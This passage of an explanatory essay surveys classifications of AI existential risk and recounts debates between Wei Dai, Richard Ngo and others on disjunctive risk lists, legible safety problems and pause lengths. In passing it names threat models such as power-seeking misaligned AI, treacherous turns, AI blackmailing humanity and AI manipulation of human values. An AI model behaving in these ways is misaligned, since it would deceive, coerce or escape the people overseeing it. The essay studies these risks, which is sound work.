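Alexey Turchin, who had made the earlier map of AI failures, described his classification in a comment under Dai's post. It sorts failures by outward behaviour and by whether they happen before AIs reach human level, while they overtake people, or afterwards. For example, two AIs might go to war, or one might blackmail humanity with a doomsday weapon. A system on which everyone depends might also stop because of accumulated errors or a philosophical problem it can't resolve.

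Starting with weak AIs helped Turchin include in his comment a danger that Dai's list did not spell out until entry 34, narrow AI that helps people make biological weapons. The drawback is that one behaviour can have many causes. An AI might seize power because of a misplaced minus sign or an inner optimizer, and an engineer would fix these in quite different ways. Turchin's scheme is therefore more useful for spotting warning signs than for choosing what to repair.

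Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022) uses a tree instead of a list. Its four main branches are misaligned AI that seeks power, AI that worsens other sources of existential risk, AI that worsens "risk factors", and extreme suffering caused by conflict between AIs. A risk factor leaves people less able to deal with whatever might destroy the future, but doesn't destroy it by itself. Clarke puts the harm done by persuasion tools under risk factors, which seems a better place for entry 33 than its own line beside treacherous turns.

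But the boundary is hard to draw. One commenter wanted to group dangerous technologies with the risk factors. Clarke replied that he had meant cases such as a pathogen that kills everyone, but agreed that the line was fuzzy. The tree also has a single box for misaligned, power-seeking AI, whereas Dai has separate entries for the faults that could produce it. It has no branch for errors in metaethics or decision theory. Clarke called the tree a quick attempt and did not consider it fully satisfying.

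The largest of these projects has a team to maintain it, which Dai's list lacked. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected risks named in existing frameworks, starting with about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records three further versions by December 2025. The team's March 2026 journal article gives the total as 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

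They extract each risk with a quotation and page number, then classify it twice. One classification records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it comes before or after the system is deployed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the other classification has seven domains and 24 subdomains. A reader can trace any entry to its source, which is close to the literature links that Kokotajlo wanted. Covering many frameworks is also useful, because according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, even the most thorough one in the first review missed about 30 per cent of the risks found across all of them.

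The total counts some dangers more than once, since different frameworks often describe the same one. The database lists biased decisions and the environmental harm from data centres alongside human extinction, so anyone interested only in existential risk has to filter out many entries. Its domains cover many of Dai's entries, including concentration of power, weapons and conflict between AIs, but have no heading for mistakes about metaethics or metaphilosophy. A risk can also enter the database only after someone has put it into a framework, whereas Dai could add one that a reader had just thought of.

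The same MIT group has since added an expert survey of which risks matter most, a tracker of real incidents and a database of countermeasures. An MIT AI Risk Initiative prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, links these collections so that a risk is connected to its incidents and possible countermeasures. It is still not the graph Dai had in mind.

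## What a long list proves and how it guides the choice of problems

A list of 35 dangers might be evidence for AI risk because it is so long, but it can also be read as evidence against the risk. Shah described both readings in January 2020 in his survey of the field, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which links to Dai's list. Researchers believed different arguments and were aiming for different "success stories", and an outsider might count that against the risk, since one really convincing argument should have won most of them over. Shah thought it unclear which reading was right.

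### How the entries add up

Dai and Kokotajlo did not assign probabilities to their entries, so the ones below are invented for illustration. If *n* entries are independent and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Assumption about the 35 entries | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent, 2% each | about 51% |
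| Independent, 0.1% each | about 3% |
| All depend on one premise with a 30% chance of being true, and have 2% each if it is | about 15% |

The total depends heavily on whether the right figure for a typical entry is 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and nobody can tell which from a single line of text. In the last row, the entries share a premise, such as that AIs will become far more capable than people, so the total can't rise above 30 per cent however many entries anyone adds. The real entries are not independent, since they overlap and some make others more likely.

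Optimists can make disjunctive arguments too. Shah's survey lists several separate reasons why catastrophe might not happen: there may be no problem to begin with, researchers may fix it after smaller accidents reveal it, or people may agree not to build unaligned AI. He thought the field broadly accepted a simpler case for safety work that doesn't depend on a list. Superhuman AIs won't necessarily treat people well, so developers should have a good technical reason, which they currently lack, to expect that these systems will.

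### Richard Ngo's objection

In May 2020 Dai argued about the list with Richard Ngo, a safety researcher. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) had called some AI designs safer than others, and Dai asked what Ngo meant. Ngo answered that the main arguments for danger depend on an AI having certain properties, such as agency and unbounded goals, so an AI with less of these properties is safer. Dai disagreed. He wrote that arguments for AI risk are highly disjunctive, and that probably only a few very specific designs are both feasible and safe. On this view, making an AI less agentic would answer only some of the arguments.

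Ngo replied that almost all arguments are bad, especially arguments about the future, which have to invent new concepts. He thought belief in an argument should follow an S-shaped curve, staying close to zero until people have put a lot of work into its assumptions and possible flaws. Most of Dai's entries had not been critically examined in even one blog post. Ngo suspected that the few well-developed arguments made the others seem more credible than was justified. He asked whether the others would still be compelling if Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, were wrong about intelligence explosions and Christiano were wrong about influence-seeking AIs. If the others shared premises with those two arguments, they weren't very disjunctive.

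Dai pointed out that he had written many of his arguments for a world where Yudkowsky is wrong, so there is no intelligence explosion, and Christiano is wrong too, so someone manages to build an AI that tries to do what its operators intend. Ngo accepted this and retracted his "pointed questions". The list therefore doesn't depend on its two most famous arguments, though many of its entries are still premised on very capable AI.

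Ngo still held that anyone who proposes a way for the world to end has the burden of proof. He thought Dai was claiming something even bolder, that AI would be more dangerous than anything before it even if it did what its operators intended. Dai presumed the opposite, that making something smarter than people is dangerous unless its makers know exactly what they are doing. He argued that the harm civilisation can do to itself has grown with its power, as the world wars and the risk of nuclear war show. He compared Ngo to someone before the nuclear age who assumes that nuclear weapons won't add much to the risk of devastation unless they might set fire to the atmosphere, and who therefore asks only for bombs that can't do that. Dai was less worried about extinction than about people surviving while good values governed only a small part of the universe. He didn't think that claim was extraordinary,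 since the world has often gone badly by some group's standards.

They even drew opposite lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic, then a few months old. Dai saw needless deaths on a huge scale, while Ngo was encouraged that democracies had been able to lock down and that food supplies had held up.

Dai offered to amend his posts to meet people's main objections, because he was "too lazy" and too easily distracted to write long papers. Ngo doubted that this would work, since it would remove only the flaws that he happened to spot. He wanted a series of posts or a paper. A list of thirty items made it hard to know where to start, he added, and suggested that their average quality was low. He did agree to read three posts of Dai's choice:

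- **Economies of scale.** Dai had argued that AIs' low coordination costs would favour very large organisations. Ngo expected differences in the AIs' intelligence to matter far more. He also asked why competition would be fierce in an age of plenty, and noted that if all the AIs obey one person, that person is a dictator. He found the scenario possible but far from coherent.
- **Metaphilosophy.** Ngo thought that Dai's description of philosophy fitted any kind of thinking, including the choice of a chess move. He couldn't tell what it would mean to solve metaphilosophy.
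- **Corruption of human values.** Ngo doubted that people would fail in the way machine-learning systems do, since people are smarter and keep each other in check. The part about deliberate manipulation made sense to him, but he thought that showing it to be an existential risk would take a lot more work.

Ngo's general complaint was that Dai reasoned too abstractly. He argued that someone a thousand years ago might have called progress in "metatheology" the most important thing for the future, and he wanted a description of metaphilosophy so clear that nobody could have written its equivalent for metatheology. Another participant asked him to imagine getting unlimited power before he had time to sort out his conflicting moral intuitions. Ngo answered that so much power would also bring many more acceptable choices, so he didn't see how anyone could easily cause an irreversible catastrophe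 by accident.

Ngo's standard is reasonable for anyone who wants to put a probability on an entry, but it is too strict for a list of reminders, because people are unlikely to examine a danger that nobody has written down. His remark about average quality also matters less than it seems to, because weak entries mainly take up readers' time. They lower the average without lowering the chance that at least one entry comes true.

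Researchers have since done part of the work he asked for on some entries. Kulveit and colleagues wrote a full paper on the gradual loss of human influence, and researchers have run large experiments on persuasion. Ngo had questioned Dai's assumption that a manipulative AI could easily "just check" someone's values. The persuasion experiments of 2026 made a similar check by asking participants to rate a policy before and after a conversation. Such ratings could be used to train an AI to persuade, though an opinion on one policy is much narrower than a person's values.

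### One remedy for several entries

The list can also influence what people choose to work on. In 2019 a commenter under Dai's original post warned against devising a separate solution for every entry. Dozens of patches might deal with every danger on the list and still be useless against dangers nobody has thought of, just as a statistical model with enough adjustable parts can match all the data it has but predict new data badly (overfitting). The commenter preferred simple ideas that address several entries at once. For example, inspecting code before running it, the remedy already suggested for mind crime (entry 17), might also help with inner optimizers (entry 4).

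The critic thought the inspection itself might do harm, so the commenter suggested working in stages. People would inspect the first program, which would inspect the next, and so on. The critic asked whether anyone could prove that this chain of trust would hold all the way up to a superhuman AI, but granted that it might hold part of the way.

Checking code would do nothing about a race between developers or premature value lock-in, so it addresses only a small part of the list. Extra time would help with far more of the risks.

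### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai proposed a different way to choose problems. A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai treated the two categories as simplifying a spectrum.

Dai assumed that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while they can see an unsolved safety problem. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to delay deployment, which leaves less time to solve any illegible problems that remain. As a result, work on highly legible problems could do little good or even some harm. Solving illegible problems directly is also unpromising, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't understand. He concluded that the most valuable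 work is to make illegible problems legible, which he considered almost as good as solving them.

Dai thought of the argument while trying to understand why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field. He said an earlier discussion about philosophers and AI safety had also partly inspired it. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he urged philosophers to explain the hard problems to researchers, leaders and the public before trying to solve them.

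Several commenters doubted that leaders would delay deployment over any problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if they knew it had a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai answered that the argument still works if we replace "legible" problems with whichever problems actually delay deployment. This keeps the argument valid but makes its conclusion much less important, because if almost nothing delays deployment, solving legible problems does little harm and making other problems legible gains little time.

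Another critic applied the same doubt to Carlsmith's job. The critic argued that Anthropic was unlikely to delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The critic added that problems often become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can then run experiments on them. Dai had assumed, when comparing problems, that they were equally easy to work on.

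Some legible problems may also have to be solved first. Dai attributed this objection to Christiano, who had defended training models on human ratings as preparation for the harder task of aligning much more capable systems. Dai questioned how much the harder task depends on such training, and asked whether Christiano should consider problems even less legible than either.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, was more worried that solutions to legible problems often make illegible ones worse, and gave training on human ratings as his main example. But he distrusted any argument that people should avoid an improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai replied that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth had already said that capabilities research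 is different because it builds the dangerous thing directly.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which problems will become legible without help. One commenter thought Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, had already given the core of Dai's argument in a 2023 talk about how he chooses projects. In this commenter's view, many researchers expect alignment failures to become obvious as AI improves and want solutions ready by then. Dai is less hopeful that leaders will notice the philosophical problems in time.

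He also applied the argument to campaigns against superintelligence. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns the public about AI takeover, was relying too much on that one danger. If someone made a breakthrough in alignment, he argued, the public would see no further reason to hold back, even though many other problems would remain. A long list is therefore useful in such campaigns even if it proves nothing about the total risk.

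People were still linking to the essay in 2026. Ten comments did so between January and May, in threads on subjects as different as training new safety researchers and human intelligence enhancement. The links show that people found the idea relevant, but not necessarily that they agreed with it.

### Dai's list of November 2025

Many readers asked for examples of illegible problems. On 9 November 2025 Dai posted a list of 25 problems, in four groups, that he had tried over the years to make more legible. The last column below roughly matches them to the older entries.

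| Group | Examples | Related older entries |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical problems | Decision theory, metaethics, metaphilosophy | 8, 9, 10, 12 |
| Problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas | Utilitarianism, corrigibility, "provable" safety | 11, in part |
| Human-AI safety | Conflicts between people's values, power that corrupts, manipulation by AI | 14, 15, 16, 27 |
| Meta and strategy | Concentration of power, racing under safety constraints, AI's competence at philosophy | 7, 25, 28 |

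The new list keeps most of the philosophical problems from 2019 and the worry about human values, but it has no separate items for inner optimizers, treacherous turns, coding errors or mind crime. Dai may still worry about these, because the list covers only what he has tried to explain himself. One addition is the idea that human morality often comes from competition for status, with frightening results.

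A commenter asked whether anyone outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's circle had made progress on these problems. Dai could think of little besides work on decision theory at the Center on Long-Term Risk and some attempted solutions by Christiano. But he thought a better measure was how many leaders, officials and voters now understood the problems, and that his main weakness there was having few readers outside LessWrong, the forum where he posts. He considered having a language model turn his posts into a book, since he wasn't motivated to write one himself.

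Another commenter argued, much like Ngo, that the longer a problem goes without anyone describing clearly how it would lead to catastrophe, the less likely it is to lead to one. The commenter suggested recording how much time people had spent trying to write such a description for each problem. This would be a useful addition to either list, because it would distinguish dangers nobody has examined from those people have examined without finding much.

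Dai found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about explaining so many problems to everyone who matters. He preferred the idea, from a discussion with the commenter Will Petillo, of convincing leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see. Leaders would then know that it is risky to base deployment decisions only on the problems they can see.

### Long pauses and short ones

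According to one item on the 2025 list, disjunctive risk may make a short pause in AI development worth surprisingly little compared with a long one. If any one of several unsolved problems could ruin the future, a good outcome requires solving all of them, which is unlikely in the early years even if work on each is going well.

MacAskill had argued nearly the opposite of Dai's view. He thought that each doubling of the time available during an intelligence explosion is worth no more than the one before. Going from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as going from one decade to two, and would be far easier to achieve. One of his reasons was that research usually yields less as it goes on. Dai replied with an example in which the chance of solving one problem is 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10) after *x* years. The first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 12.5.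 But if four such problems all have to be solved, the first decade adds about 25 points to the chance of solving them all, and the second adds about 27.

The effect is stronger when no work has been done yet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are five independent problems and researchers solve each by year *t* with probability 1 − exp(−*t*/10).

| Year | One given problem solved | All five solved |
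|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 1% |
| 10 | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 86% | 48% |

For a single problem, each year adds less than the one before, but for all five together the yearly gains grow until about year 16 and then shrink. With more problems, the gains peak later.

This assumes that solving some of the five problems doesn't help unless all of them are solved. If each solution makes the future somewhat better even without the others, the early years are worth the most, as MacAskill expected. They are also worth the most if one breakthrough would solve all five, the kind of remedy the commenter on overfitting hoped for. Dai also gave two reasons to value later years more that don't depend on the number of problems. People with enhanced intelligence could grow up during a long pause and speed up the work, and the last bit of progress before humanity understands what to do about AI might be worth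 more than everything before it.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote that without a pause of perhaps several decades, people probably can't reduce all the risks other than takeover to an acceptable level. He named AI welfare, concentration of power and AI-powered persuasion. One commenter replied that even decades might not be enough, since people have tried for centuries to get those who act on others' behalf to do so faithfully. Another was sure that no achievable pause would be more than a "speed bump". If so, Dai's reasoning implies that the pauses campaigners could get would do very little.

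In a separate discussion, Dai answered that there can be more than one pause. An early one could set a precedent and create the institutions for later ones, and developers could use the time to build AIs that are good at philosophy and strategy. The other participant thought that a pause shortly after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing, and that one might do ten times more good once AI could help with the problems. Dai feared that by then AIs might be better at making bad philosophical arguments sound convincing than at finding good ones.
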